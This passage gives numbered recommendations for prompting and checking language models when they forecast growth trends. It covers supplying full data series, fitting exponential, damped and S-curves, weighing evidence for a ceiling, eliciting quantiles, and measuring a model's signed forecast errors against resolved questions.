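1. Give the model the whole series, with dates, units and the latest value. This prevents a forecast that starts from an old level. Tests on models support it only indirectly, since recent news articles generally improved their answers to questions about current events.

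2. Fit several curves, preferably with code, before asking for a forecast. At a minimum, these should include an exponential, a damped trend and an S-curve. In the example, the exponential gives 16 months and a damped trend with φ = 0.9 gives 22. The planner can then ask which curve the evidence favours, instead of accepting a single date whose assumptions are hidden. Statisticians have tested these curves on thousands of series, but there seems to be no test of whether seeing several of them improves a language model's forecast.

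3. State the evidence for a ceiling, including roughly where it is. Suppose the measure would double every four months if it had no ceiling. On a logistic curve, a ceiling of 1,000 hours delays the threshold only from 16 to 17 months, one of 320 hours delays it to 20 months, and one of 200 hours to 25 months. A vague expectation that growth must end someday is therefore no reason to forecast a much later date. The planner needs evidence of a limit fairly close to 160 hours, such as a shortage of chips or a test that runs out of hard tasks. The evidence from models is suggestive at best. More capable models forecast simulated epidemics better than weaker ones when the prompt gave the size of the population, but those tests also differed in other ways from the ones where they did worse.

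4. Ask for quantiles and doubling times as well as a date. A median of 22 months implies an average doubling time of 5.5 months, and the planner can ask what would lengthen it from four. Stating growth as a doubling time makes people's forecasts more accurate, but this seems to be untested on models. Researchers have often asked models for quantiles, which exposed errors that a median would have hidden but didn't correct them. It also helps to ask in a separate conversation for the probability of reaching 160 hours within 16 months. Some of the models in CUSP gave dates that contradicted their own probabilities, and a planner who finds such a contradiction shouldn't rely on either answer.

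5. Check the model's signed errors on questions that resolved after its knowledge cutoff. The planner should choose the series without looking at how they turned out and keep rising and falling ones apart. Researchers have measured signed errors in models, and recalibration has improved the probabilities of tournament bots. Nobody seems to have tested whether correcting a model's trend forecasts for its past lean makes the next ones better.

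The last check needs a lot of data. Suppose a model damps trends with φ = 0.9. Its forecast is 0.1 doublings too low after four months and 0.9 doublings too low after 16 months. A recent model's training cutoff may be less than a year old, so the planner can check only the short forecasts, where the error is small. If individual errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the planner needs about 100 unrelated series to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.05, which makes a bias of 0.1 doublings just detectable. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 100 series give only about as much information as two independent ones, so a hundred AI benchmarks would be a poor choice because they move together. Simulated series allow checks at any horizon, but the planner again has to decide how many of them should level off.
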